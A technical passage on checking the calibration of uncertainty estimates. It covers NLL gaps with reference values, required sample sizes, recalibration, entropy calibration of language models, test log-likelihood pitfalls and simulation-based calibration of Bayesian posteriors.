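The simulated reference in step 3 comes from Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), whose *Uncertain of uncertainties?* compares ways to check the uncertainty estimates of machine-learning models for chemical properties. They show why the reference is needed with two sets of artificial errors, both drawn from normal distributions with exactly the stated standard deviations. Both sets are therefore perfectly calibrated, yet one has an NLL of 2.33 and the other 3.39. The entropy of a normal distribution rises with the logarithm of its standard deviation, so we would expect a difference of 1.06 nats if the second set's standard deviations were typically 2.9 times as large as the first's.

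For one-dimensional normal beliefs, the reference can be calculated without simulation. If z is the error divided by the stated standard deviation, each case contributes ½(z² − 1) to the gap. If the beliefs are calibrated, z² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the contribution has mean 0 and standard deviation √2/2 ≈ 0.707. With N independent cases, the standard error of the average gap is 0.707/√N.

Suppose the thermometer analyst checks 200 rooms. Her reference is 1.072 nats with a standard error of 0.05. If true temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 instead of the 1 she assumes, her realised NLL will be around 1.822, which is 15 standard errors above the reference. Even with only 20 rooms, she would detect this error about 85% of the time.

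Simulation is useful when the entropy has no simple formula, as with most mixtures of normal distributions. It also helps when there are few cases, because the average of z² then has a noticeably skewed distribution. The analyst can replace ±1.96 standard errors with the range that contains the middle 95% of the simulated averages.

The cases in step 1 must also resemble those in which people will rely on the beliefs. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, trained neural networks to predict y from x using data with no examples of x between 0.35 and 0.65, then tested them on the whole range from 0 to 1. A group of five networks had an average NLL of 36.4 on the test data, while the true distribution scored −1.59. Cases held out from the training data would have had the same gap, so they could not have revealed the failure.

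### Forecasts made in sequence

Successive days of weather are not independent, but a forecaster can still be tested on them. Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, describes a suitable test, which he and Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch developed in 1993. Let pᵢ be the forecast probability of rain on day i, and let xᵢ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The test statistic is

Z = Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

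If each forecast is the correct probability given everything that has happened so far, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution over a long sequence. Dependence between days does not invalidate this result, because each discrepancy xᵢ − pᵢ has mean zero given the past, as in the proof of Dawid's calibration theorem. Its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which gives the denominator. A tester needs to know only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the process that produces the weather.

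The same reasoning applies to the NLL gap, again provided that each forecast takes all earlier outcomes into account. For a yes-or-no forecast, a day's contribution to the gap is

NLL − entropy = (x − p) log((1 − p)/p)

This is Dawid's discrepancy multiplied by a weight, which is −4.6 for a forecast of 99% and zero for a forecast of 50%. A forecaster who says 50% every day scores 0.693 nats each day whether or not it rains, so his gap is zero even if it rains on all of the next 100 days. Dawid's Z would be 10 in that case, so both are worth computing.

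For numerical forecasts, Dawid recommends checking the order of the PIT values as well as their distribution. If each forecast correctly takes the past into account, the PIT values are independent and uniform. A long run of high values shows that the forecasts were too low for some time and the forecaster didn't correct them, even if a later run of low values makes the overall distribution uniform.

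### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the beliefs are normal and correctly centred, but actual errors are 1.1 times as large as the stated standard deviations imply. The average of z² is then 1.21, and the expected gap is 0.105 nats. It equals 1.96 standard errors when

N = (1.96 × 0.707 / 0.105)² ≈ 174

Another test is to count how often the truth falls outside the 95% interval. With errors 1.1 times too large, this happens in 7.5% of cases instead of 5%. The standard deviation per case is √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218, so the excess equals 1.96 standard errors at about 300 cases. Counting takes more cases than NLL because it ignores how far inside or outside the interval the truth falls.

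| Actual errors relative to stated | Coverage at 95% | Expected gap (nats) | Cases needed, NLL gap | Cases needed, counting misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times | 97.1% | −0.095 | 213 | 431 |
| 1.05 times | 93.8% | 0.051 | 731 | 1,280 |
| 1.1 times | 92.5% | 0.105 | 174 | 297 |
| 1.25 times | 88.3% | 0.281 | 24 | 41 |

At these sample sizes the expected result is only just significant, so the test misses the error about half the time. To detect a factor of 1.1 with 80% probability, the gap test needs about 400 cases and counting needs about 685.

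If the beliefs are about a position on a map and both coordinates have the same scale error, the test needs half as many cases as it would for a single coordinate. The NLL gap doubles, but the standard deviation per case rises only from 0.707 to 1.

A gap close to zero also limits how large a uniform scale error could be. If 1,000 cases give a gap of exactly zero, its 95% confidence interval is ±0.044 nats, which corresponds to actual errors between 0.955 and 1.043 times their stated size. If the errors are normal and the scale error is the same everywhere, the coverage of 95% intervals is between 94% and 96%. Counting misses in the same 1,000 cases and finding 5% gives a slightly wider range for coverage, from 93.6% to 96.4%, but requires neither assumption.

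### Shared errors and heavy tails

The formula 0.707/√N is too small if cases share errors and the beliefs do not account for this sharing. Suppose an analyst measures the temperatures of rooms in groups of ten, using a different thermometer for each group. Each thermometer has its own unknown bias, so the standardised errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Each belief can still be calibrated on its own if its variance allows for the bias.

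For normal errors, if two values of z have a correlation of 0.5, their squares have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the average gap is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 times as large as the formula gives, and the standard error is 1.8 times as large. An analyst who ignores this will reject calibrated beliefs 28% of the time instead of 5%. The simulation in step 3 has the same flaw, because it draws each truth independently. A better method is to average the gap over each thermometer's ten rooms and compute the standard error from the spread of those averages.

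Heavy-tailed errors can make the test reject even when the stated standard deviations are right. Suppose the errors follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. The expected gap is still zero, because the average of z² is still 1. But the standard deviation of z² is twice as large, so in large samples the test rejects about 33% of the time.

Whether rejecting this belief is a false alarm depends on what the user needs. The 95% interval contains the truth in 94.7% of cases, which is close enough for most purposes. But errors above four standard deviations are about 56 times as frequent as the normal belief implies. Someone who relies on the belief to rule out large errors should want the test to reject it, but the test does so only a third of the time, so it is a poor way to find the fault.

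An analyst who wants to check only the standard deviations can use a test by the chemist Pascal Pernot, which Rasmussen and colleagues also apply. The test resamples the observed values of z many times, computes their variance each time, and checks whether the resulting 95% confidence interval contains 1. It estimates the standard error from the data and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. But it is still unreliable when the tails are very heavy, because a single case can dominate the variance.

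### Checking the gap in groups

Rasmussen and colleagues tested several models that predict a property of a molecule and output a standard deviation for each prediction. Nine of them were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and use the spread of those predictions as the standard deviation. The forests predicted logP, a measure of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water. Each forest was trained on a different number of molecules, from 100 to 150,000, and all were tested on the same 5,000.

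To look for errors that cancel, Rasmussen and colleagues sorted the test molecules by stated standard deviation and divided them into bins of 250. For each bin they plotted the root mean square of the actual errors against the root mean square of the stated standard deviations. If the beliefs are calibrated, the points lie close to a line through the origin with slope 1.

| Model | Realised NLL | Reference NLL (standard error) | Slope of binned errors |
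|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 100 training molecules | 1.73 | 1.46 (0.01) | 0.62 |
| Random forest, 1,000 training molecules | 1.42 | 1.40 (0.01) | 0.55 |
| Random forest, 150,000 training molecules | 1.11 | 1.09 (0.01) | 0.69 |
| Graph neural network, 150,000 molecules | −0.46 | −0.45 (0.01) | 1.85 |
| Evidential network, ionisation energies | 0.90 | 0.89 (0.04) | 0.27 |

The test clearly rejects the forest with 100 training molecules. Its gap of 0.27 nats implies that actual errors were about 1.24 times as large as stated. The forest with 1,000 training molecules has a gap of only 0.02 nats, about two standard errors, but its slope is further from 1 than those of the other eight forests.

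The fitted line for that forest gives the actual error as 0.55 times the stated standard deviation plus 0.45. A stated value of 0.7 therefore means an actual error of about 0.84, and a stated value of 1.3 means about 1.17. If the errors are normal, 95% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second. These deviations from 95% nearly cancel in the overall gap, but they matter to a chemist who screens thousands of molecules and keeps the ones with the most certain predictions, whose stated errors are too small.

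Repeating the NLL test within each bin would have revealed the problem. With 250 molecules per bin, the standard error is 0.045 nats. The expected gap is about +0.21 nats (4.7 standard errors) where the stated standard deviation is 0.7, and about −0.10 nats (2.2 standard errors) where it is 1.3.

Testing in bins requires more cases, because detecting a factor of 1.1 in one bin takes 174 cases in that bin. Testing ten bins also makes a false positive more likely. If all the beliefs are calibrated, at least one of ten bins will exceed 1.96 standard errors about 40% of the time. Raising the threshold to 2.81 brings this back to 5%.

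The thermometer analyst states the same variance for every room, so binning by stated uncertainty does not help her, but she can group rooms by the centre of her belief. With the wrong prior, her expected gap after a reading of y is 0.30 + 0.09y² nats, or 0.30 at a reading of 0 and 2.55 at a reading of 5.

### How other calibration measures compare

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 measures of the quality of stated uncertainties on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets. The researchers also applied four recalibration methods to models trained on the real data. For nearly every combination of method and data set, at least one measure improved while another got worse. A developer could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing which measure to report.

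To find out which measures were right, they also simulated predictions that were calibrated by construction and then distorted them in known ways. Multiplying every stated standard deviation by 0.9 usually changed NLL by less than 3%, their threshold for a meaningful change. They concluded that NLL is largely insensitive to errors in the stated uncertainty alone.

This conclusion holds for NLL without a reference value. Multiplying the standard deviations by 0.9 lowers the entropy by 0.105 nats and raises the gap between NLL and entropy from zero to 0.117, so NLL rises by only 0.012. The gap would reach 1.96 standard errors after about 140 cases. A percentage threshold also suits NLL poorly, because changing units adds a constant to the score and so changes the percentage. When Wibbeke and colleagues distorted the predicted values too, NLL was the only proper scoring rule in the comparison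 that reliably got worse.

They recommend the *expected normalised calibration error* (ENCE), which uses the same bins as the plots by Rasmussen and colleagues. For each bin, it takes the absolute difference between the actual and stated root mean square error, divides it by the stated one, and averages the results over the bins. They advise using at least 500 to 1,000 cases, with about 100 per bin.

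ENCE needs a reference value too, because chance alone makes it positive. With 100 cases per bin and normal errors, calibrated beliefs have an ENCE of about 0.06. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) found that this reference depends too strongly on the distribution used to simulate the errors. With the t distribution above, for example, the reference rises to roughly 0.1, close to the 0.11 that results from normal errors when the stated standard deviations are 10% too small. An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the error distribution can't use the ENCE to tell these two situations apart. It is safer to report the difference in each bin, with its sign and a confidence interval computed from the data.

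### Recalibration as a second test

Another way to test calibration is to try to improve the beliefs using past outcomes:

1. Divide the cases with known truths into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose an adjustment, such as multiplying every variance by one factor. For normal beliefs, the factor with the lowest NLL is the average of z².
3. On the second part, subtract each case's NLL under the adjusted belief from its NLL under the stated belief.
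4. Average these differences and compute their standard error.

The average reduction in NLL on fresh data estimates a lower bound on the calibration loss. With the wrong prior, the best single factor lowers the NLL to 1.531, which recovers 0.292 of the 0.515 nats lost. About 50 fresh rooms are enough for this expected reduction to equal 1.96 standard errors.

A more flexible adjustment can recover the rest. If the analyst plots past true temperatures against her stated means, she finds a slope of 1.6 and a variance of 0.8 around the line. Multiplying each mean by 1.6 and stating a variance of 0.8 gives the correct posterior, with an NLL of 1.307.

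Recalibration can also reveal errors that don't produce a gap between the realised NLL and its reference. The graph neural network in the table had a realised NLL within about one standard error of its reference, although its large uncertainties were too small and its small ones too large. Rasmussen and colleagues fitted a more flexible formula for its variances on separate validation data, and the NLL on the test molecules fell from −0.46 to −0.48. This suggests a calibration loss of at least 0.02 nats. The evidence would be stronger if they had chosen the new formula before seeing how the old one failed on the same test molecules.

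The reduction in NLL must be measured on fresh data. Fitting one factor to N cases lowers the NLL on those cases by about 1/(2N) nats even if the beliefs were already calibrated, and raises it by about the same amount on new cases. With 50 cases, this is 0.01 nats, which equals the calibration loss when errors are 1.1 times as large as the beliefs imply. Correcting a miscalibration of that size with a factor fitted to 50 cases would therefore, on average, not improve the NLL on new cases.

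Small losses are also hard to measure. With errors 1.1 times too large, the expected reduction in NLL from using the correct factor reaches 1.96 standard errors only after about 900 fresh cases, compared with 174 for the gap test. The extra cases make it possible to measure how much better the beliefs could be, while the gap test can show only that they are wrong.

An analyst who wants only to refute calibration needs fewer cases and can check after every one. Before learning each true value, she chooses an adjusted belief using only earlier cases. She then divides the adjusted belief's density at the true value by the stated belief's density there, and multiplies the ratios across cases. If each true value is a draw from the stated belief given the past, each ratio has an expected value of 1 given the past. By Ville's inequality, the product then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching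 20.

The product reaches 20 when the total NLL saved reaches log 20, or 3.0 nats. If she already knows the best single factor, her expected total saving reaches 3.0 nats after about 10 rooms with the wrong prior, or about 310 cases when errors are 1.1 times too large.

### Entropy calibration of language models

The same test applies to a language model. Human-written text is the truth, and the model's own continuations are the simulated truths of step 3. Researchers call a model *entropy-calibrated* if its realised and reference NLL agree.

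Cao and colleagues measured the gap in four families of openly available models: Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models, which had 410 million to 72 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. Each data set had 5,000 examples, with 128 tokens (words or word fragments) of human text to continue and a limit of 1,024 tokens per example.

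The models' NLL on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning of a text to the end. The entropy of their own text kept rising, so the gap became more negative as the text got longer. A low NLL on human text does not prevent this. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a bound that Braverman and colleagues had derived for the gap over a whole text:

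|gap| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (T log M + log(1/ε))

Here T is the number of tokens, M is the number of different tokens, and ε is how far the model's NLL per token exceeds the lowest possible value. With ε = 0.01 nats and T = 1,000, the bound is about 4.5 times the largest entropy a text of that length can have, so it does not rule out any gap.

Cao and colleagues tested whether larger models are better calibrated by fitting the gap as a power of the number of parameters. The exponent was about −0.05 for the two prose data sets and −0.3 for code. At these rates, a model with ten times as many parameters has an 11% smaller gap on prose and a 50% smaller gap on code. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster with size, with exponents of about −0.13 and −0.35.

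Cao and colleagues explain the difference between prose and code with a simple model of how errors accumulate. Suppose a language model goes off course whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. In their data, α is close to 1 for prose, which gives an exponent near zero, and 1.5 for code, which gives −0.33. In prose, more training data keeps adding new rare tokens, so this chance hardly falls. The predictions match the measured exponents fairly well, but three data sets are too few to establish the explanation.

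Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the entropy of the models' text and raised their NLL on human text. In the largest tuned models, the entropy fell below the NLL, so the gap changed sign. Llama 3 was an exception because its calibration error grew after tuning, but Cao and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer was misconfigured. A positive gap is harder to interpret as overconfidence in a tuned model, because developers do not tune models to imitate average human text.

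These results are all average gaps, which can hide opposite errors on different prompts. Cao and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which the average NLL must equal h among all prompts where the model's entropy is h. They suggest grouping prompts by entropy to achieve it, much as Rasmussen and colleagues grouped molecules by stated uncertainty. However, Cao and colleagues tested only the overall average.

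Lowering the temperature can close the gap, but it raises the NLL on human text. Cao and colleagues propose making a token less likely if the text that follows it would have high entropy. They prove that this nearly closes the gap without raising the NLL, provided the future entropy is predicted accurately. The method is not yet practical because it needs a separate predictor for every possible token at every position in the text.

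## Checking a posterior over parameters that are never observed

The tests above compare a belief with a known truth, such as the measured property of a molecule or the words a person wrote. Many posteriors instead describe model parameters that nobody will ever observe, such as the slope of a regression line or the death rate in a model of an animal population. Without the true values of these parameters, an analyst cannot compute their NLL.

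An analyst who can't observe the parameters can still check the posterior in two common ways. She can score its predictions of new data, or she can simulate data from known parameters and compare the posterior with them. Scoring tests how well the model predicts real data, and simulation tests whether the posterior is computed correctly under the model, so a posterior can pass either check and fail the other.

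### Scoring predictions of new data

A posterior over θ implies a distribution for the next observation, called the *posterior predictive distribution*. It is the likelihood averaged over the posterior q(θ):

q(y_new) = ∫ p(y_new | θ) q(θ) dθ

After one thermometer reading y, the predictive distribution for the next reading in the same room is N(y/2, 1.5). The variance is 0.5 from uncertainty about the temperature plus 1 from the error of the new reading. The analyst can take more readings and compute their average NLL under this distribution. Many papers report the negative of this average, called the *test log-likelihood*.

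Researchers often use test log-likelihood to choose between programs that approximate the same posterior. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh et al., 2024) gives examples in which the worse approximation gets the better score.

In one example, 100 observations scatter around the line y = x, and the variance of the noise grows with x. The model is a straight line with unknown slope and intercept, but its noise variance is fixed at 1. Deshpande and colleagues computed the exact posterior, a close normal approximation, and four copies of that approximation with larger variances. They scored each on 10,000 new observations, and the wider copies scored better. The exact 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.63 to 1.07, so an analyst would conclude that y increases with x. The best-scoring approximation gives an interval from −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so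 an analyst using it would not reach that conclusion.

The wide approximation scores well because it makes up for noise that the model leaves out. The real noise variance averages about 1.8. The best-scoring approximation has a slope variance of about 0.34, and if the intercept has the same variance, uncertainty about the line adds an average of 0.68 to the predictive variance, bringing its average to 1.68. This is close to the real noise variance, although the analyst knows the line much better than this posterior implies.

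Another example involves SWAG, which runs an optimiser with steps large enough to keep it moving around the best solution, then fits a normal distribution to the solutions it visits. Deshpande and colleagues generated 500 observations from the curve y = x² − 2x − 1, plus noise, and again fitted a straight line. They tried five step sizes for SWAG, from 0.001 to 10. The largest gave the best test score and the worst approximation to the posterior. With that step size, the 95% interval for the slope was −4.46 to 0.74, while the exact interval was −1.96 to −1.79.

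The exact posterior is not a reliable guide to the slope here either, because the model is wrong. The best-fitting line has a slope of −2, just outside the exact interval. The sandwich variance gives the width an interval would need for 95% coverage of the best-fitting slope in large samples:

| Data | Width needed | Width under the exact posterior | Width under the best-scoring approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
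| Uneven noise, 100 observations | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2.28 |
| Curve, 500 observations | 0.57 | 0.17 | 5.20 |

Choosing by test score replaces an interval that is too narrow with one that is four to nine times too wide.

The same effect occurs with the thermometer. Suppose its errors have a variance of 4, the analyst assumes 1, and she takes 100 readings in each room. Her estimates have an actual error variance of 0.039, but she states 0.0099. New readings vary around her estimate with variance 4.039, and her model attributes only 1 of this to noise. The posterior variance with the best predictive score is therefore 3.039. This gives a 95% error radius of 3.4 degrees, when 0.39 would be enough.

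### A correct model with little data

A worse approximation to the posterior can also get a better score when the likelihood is correct. Deshpande and colleagues generated ten observations from the line y = −2x − 1 with noise of standard deviation 0.25, and fitted a linear model with the same noise level. The exact posterior scored clearly worse than two of the widened approximations, though widening further eventually made the score worse.

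With ten observations, the exact posterior is centred some way from the true line, so a wider distribution puts more probability near that line. In the thermometer example, suppose a room is 3 degrees above 20 and the first reading is also 3. The posterior is N(1.5, 0.5), but new readings in that room centre on 3. The estimate is 1.5 degrees too low, so a posterior variance of 1.5² = 2.25 would predict the new readings best.

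This is consistent with the theorem that the correct distribution has the lowest expected NLL. Averaged over all rooms that read 3, the best posterior variance is still 0.5, provided the prior is right. But thousands of new readings in one room are evidence about only one value of θ. Similarly, Deshpande and colleagues scored many new observations, all from a single true line. That line was unlikely under their prior, since only about 2.5% of lines drawn from the prior are as far from its centre.

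### What the predictive score measures

Up to a constant, the average NLL on new data estimates the KL divergence from the distribution that generated the data to the approximate posterior's predictions. To judge the approximation, an analyst needs its distance from the exact posterior. If the exact posterior's own predictions are far from the data-generating distribution, an approximation further from the exact posterior can have a lower NLL.

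If the model is right and data are plentiful, the exact posterior's predictions approach the source, and the two distances nearly agree. But the score is then almost useless for judging a posterior's width, because uncertainty about θ contributes so little to the prediction. If the thermometer analyst halved the correct posterior variance, for example, the score would barely change.

| Readings in each room | Calibration loss, scoring the true temperature | Loss, scoring a new reading | Rooms needed for the NLL gap of new readings to reach 1.96 standard errors |
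|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.009 | about 190 |
| 100 | 0.153 | 0.000006 | about 317,000 |

In either case, about eight rooms would be enough if she could measure the true temperatures. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves more generally that, with even a moderately large sample, raising the likelihood to very different powers gives almost identical predictive performance, although the posteriors differ greatly in width. The power that predicts best is therefore poorly defined and a bad basis for an error radius.

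A low NLL on new data does not imply accurate point predictions. Deshpande and colleagues generated 100,000 observations around the line y = x with Laplace noise and fitted two models. One had normal noise and a line through the origin, so only the noise was wrong. The other had Laplace noise, but its line had to cross the vertical axis at 0.45 instead of 0. On 395,000 new observations, the Laplace model had the lower NLL, 1.389 against 1.420, with a standard error of 0.002, but the higher root mean squared error, 1.025 against 1.000. Its NLL was lower because the better noise model outweighed the misplaced line.

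Deshpande and colleagues still recommend the score when the aim is to predict future observations. The exact posterior then matters only as a way to make predictions, and the usual arguments for using it assume a correct model. When the aim is accuracy in a particular respect, such as the mean, they recommend a score chosen for that purpose.

*Predictive variational inference* (2024) searches for the distribution over parameters whose predictions score best, without trying to approximate the exact posterior. For the noisy thermometer, with the centre fixed at the usual estimate, the variance of 3.039 would score best. That distribution is useful for forecasting the next reading, but its 95% interval for the room's temperature is almost nine times too wide.

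### Simulation-based calibration

To check whether a program computes the right posterior, an analyst can create cases in which she knows the parameter. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) does this as follows:

1. Draw a parameter θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set y* from the likelihood at θ*.
3. Run the inference program on y* and take M independent draws from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of these draws are below θ*. This count is the rank of θ*, a whole number from 0 to M.
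5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and test whether all M + 1 ranks are equally common.

If the program is correct, θ* and the M draws all come from the same distribution given y*, so θ* is equally likely to have any rank among them. The rank divided by M approximates the PIT value, so analysts interpret ranks as they do PIT values. Ranks skewed toward low or high values indicate bias. Many programs produce dependent draws, so analysts thin them before computing the rank, for example by keeping every tenth draw.

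Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, using the thermometer's prior and likelihood. They deliberately made the posterior's standard deviation three times too small, which would reduce the coverage of 95% intervals to 49%. The ranks piled up at both ends. To correct the program, they measured the errors of the posterior means in the simulated cases. The root-mean-square error was 3.08 stated standard deviations, so they widened every posterior by that factor, and coverage rose to 95.1%.

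In a model of effects in eight schools, a variational approximation was about half as wide as a reference posterior, but Cai and colleagues had to widen it by a factor of about 2.5, rather than 2, to get about the right average coverage. The extra width made up for errors in the approximation's centres, which were off by amounts that varied between data sets. As a result, the corrected intervals were wider than the exact posterior's.

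### Ranking more than the parameters

A program that ignores the data and returns the prior passes this test, because its PIT values are uniform. Several earlier papers, including those by Cockayne, Lee and their colleagues, treated this as a limit of the method. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) shows that it results from ranking only parameters.

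The analyst can replace θ in step 4 with a *test quantity* f(θ, y), which may also depend on the data. She ranks f(θ*, y*) among the values of f(θ, y*) at the M draws of θ, breaking any ties at random. If the posterior is right, these ranks are uniform for every f.

Modrák and colleagues recommend the log-likelihood, log p(y* | θ), as a standard test quantity. For the thermometer it is −(y* − θ)²/2 plus a constant. Because the data came from θ*, it has a higher likelihood than a prior draw in 70% of comparisons, so its ranks are too high if the program returns the prior. If the program returns the correct posterior, the figure is 50%, because the draws are conditioned on y*.

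A theorem in the paper explains why this works. For any wrong posterior, the ratio

correct posterior density / stated posterior density

is a test quantity that exposes the error. An analyst can't normally compute it, because she does not know the correct density. But if the stated posterior is the prior, the ratio equals p(y | θ)/p(y). For given data this is proportional to the likelihood, and multiplying by a constant does not change any ranks.

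The belief N(y,1) leaves out the thermometer's prior, but ranking θ or the log-likelihood doesn't reveal the error. The ranks are uniform for both, because y − θ follows N(0,1) for the true temperature and for the draws. For this belief, the same ratio is proportional to the prior density, so ranking the prior density reveals the omission.

To see how many simulations these checks need, Modrák and colleagues tested wrong posteriors for a pair of correlated means, mostly with three observations per data set:

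- When the posterior equalled the prior, the log-likelihood revealed the error after a handful of simulations, while the ranks of the two means stayed uniform.
- When the program ignored one of the three observations, the log-likelihood needed about 20 simulations.
- When it ignored one of 20 observations, the log-likelihood had barely registered the error after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed it much sooner.
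- When each mean had the right distribution but the correlation between them was missing, the means passed and the log-likelihood was the first quantity to fail.

They also constructed a posterior whose errors for data sets with a positive average cancelled its errors for the rest. Ranking the means did not reveal this, but ranking their absolute values quickly did. They could not think of a realistic programming mistake that would produce this pattern.

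A realistic mistake came from a discussion among users of Stan, a language for Bayesian models, about how to represent several shares that add up to one and increase in size. Modrák and colleagues tested three ways to program this, one of which had a wrong exponent in a correction factor. The bias was small enough that someone looking informally at the results would probably have missed it. The ranks of the smallest share and of the prior density revealed it fairly quickly, but those of the log-likelihood took much longer because the mistake affected only the prior.

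Modrák and colleagues advise ranking each parameter, the log-likelihood and a few quantities that matter for the analysis, such as particular predictions. Each added quantity makes a false alarm more likely unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests. Passing the check on any finite list of quantities doesn't guarantee that the posterior is right.

### NLL in a simulation

The analyst knows θ* in a simulation, so if her program returns a density, she can compute the NLL of θ* and its gap from the entropy. Any excess of the stated posterior's average NLL over the exact posterior's is the average KL divergence from the exact posterior to the stated one. Simulation therefore allows a comparison with the exact posterior that NLL on new data does not.

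The average NLL also distinguishes between beliefs that are all calibrated, such as the exact posterior and the prior. Relatedly, *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) recommends also checking how narrow the posteriors are and choosing the narrowest calibrated one.

### Repeating the check around the observed data

SBC averages over all the data sets that the prior makes plausible, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the averaging also makes failures hard to trace to particular data. An analyst who already has a data set mainly wants to know whether the program works for that data set.

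Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapt the procedure to the observed data y_obs:

1. Run the program on y_obs and draw a parameter θ′ from the posterior.
2. Simulate a new data set y′ from the likelihood at θ′.
3. Run the program on y_obs and y′ together.
4. Rank θ′ among draws from this second posterior.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 and test whether the ranks are uniform.

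This is ordinary SBC with the posterior in place of the prior. By Bayes' theorem, updating the first posterior on y′ gives the same result as updating the original prior on both data sets, so θ′ and the final draws have the same distribution given y′.

Leaving y_obs out of step 3 would invalidate the check. Cai and colleagues work this out for the thermometer. After a reading of 3, θ′ averages 1.5. If the program is given only the new reading, it moves its estimate halfway to zero again, so the estimates average 0.75. Even with exact computation, θ′ is then on average 1.06 standard deviations above the estimate, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that her program is biased.

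Säilynoja and colleagues tested posterior SBC on a model of 50 groups with five observations each. The group means vary around an overall mean with standard deviation τ, and observations vary around their group's mean with standard deviation σ. The model can be programmed in two mathematically equivalent ways: the *centred* version samples the group means directly, while the *non-centred* version samples each group's offset from the overall mean in units of τ.

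Which version is easier to sample depends on how precisely the data determine each group's mean. If the data determine the means only loosely, τ may be close to zero, and the group means must then all be very close together. In the centred version, the plausible region narrows like a funnel, and the sampler has trouble reaching the narrow end. If the data determine each mean precisely, the non-centred version has the funnel instead.

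With 500 simulations, ordinary SBC found no problem in either version. Posterior SBC did, for two data sets:

| Observed data | Centred version | Non-centred version |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ widely, little noise (τ = 1.96, σ = 0.06) | calibrated | miscalibrated for the overall mean and τ |
| Groups nearly equal, much noise (τ = 0.06, σ = 1.96) | often overestimates τ | at most a slight overestimate of τ |

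An analyst who relied on ordinary SBC could have chosen the wrong version for her data. In this example, both the check and the sampler's warnings identified the problem versions, but only the ranks show which parameter is wrong and in which direction.

A study of hares and lynxes gave the opposite result. Säilynoja and colleagues fitted a predator-prey model to the numbers of pelts that the Hudson's Bay Company collected between 1900 and 1920. Their vague priors allowed many populations unlike any real one, and the sampler failed badly for some of these. Ordinary SBC showed a problem in the ranks of the log-likelihood. The failures were real, but they occurred for populations that the data had ruled out. Posterior SBC showed no problem near the real data. It was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 simulations, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250.

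### Weaknesses of checking around the observed data

Posterior SBC draws its test parameters from the posterior it is meant to check. Picchini (2026) warns in *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* that if this posterior is too narrow, the check hardly explores the region that the posterior wrongly excludes.

Posterior SBC can be much less sensitive than ordinary SBC. In the thermometer example, suppose a program always returns the right mean but half the right variance. Its 95% intervals contain the true parameter 83% of the time in ordinary SBC, but 91% of the time in posterior SBC, because the test parameters there come from a distribution that is itself too narrow. The expected NLL gap reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 70 simulations in posterior SBC, compared with 8 in ordinary SBC.

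Posterior SBC can miss a wrongly programmed prior. Suppose an analyst intends to use the prior N(0,1) but programs N(0,4). The first and second posteriors are then both exact for the wrong prior, so they agree and the ranks are uniform. Ordinary SBC would reveal the mistake because it draws θ* from the intended prior. Säilynoja and colleagues assume that the model is correctly programmed and describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a posterior.

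Picchini's *localized SBC* addresses the narrowness by drawing test parameters from a widened copy of the approximate posterior and using that copy as the prior when analysing each simulated data set. Without widening, and starting from the exact posterior, it is the same as posterior SBC. Picchini tried it on ten simulated epidemics, and the posteriors passed in eight without widening, in six at every widening factor up to 1.5, and in none at a factor of 2.

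A failure with a narrow copy still counts when a wide copy passes, because errors near the centre of the wide copy may be diluted or offset by errors further out. A failure with the wide copy does not prove that the reported posterior is wrong, because the wide copy uses a different prior.

### Misfit between the model and the world

Ordinary SBC, posterior SBC and localized SBC all simulate data from the analyst's own likelihood. They can therefore check that a program computes the posterior correctly under her model, but they cannot detect a model that fits real data poorly. As with the coverage estimates by Lee, Nicholls and Ryder, a program that computes the posterior exactly passes even if the real thermometer is noisier than the analyst assumes.

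In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), a language model writes candidate scientific models. SBC then tests a neural network on data from the simulator that generated its training data. The paper states that a good result validates the network in that setting, but not the posteriors under candidate models that may be wrong.

Detecting misfit requires real data. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends *posterior predictive checks*, which compare the observed data with data simulated from posterior draws. If an analyst takes ten readings in one room and assumes an error variance of 1, the sample variance of the readings should exceed 1.88 only 5% of the time. If the real error variance is 4, it does so about 90% of the time. These checks can be too lenient because they test the posterior on the same data used to fit it, a problem that new readings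 avoid. After 100 readings in a room, the NLL gap for new readings from this thermometer would be about 1.5 nats, which an analyst could detect with a few readings in each of several rooms.

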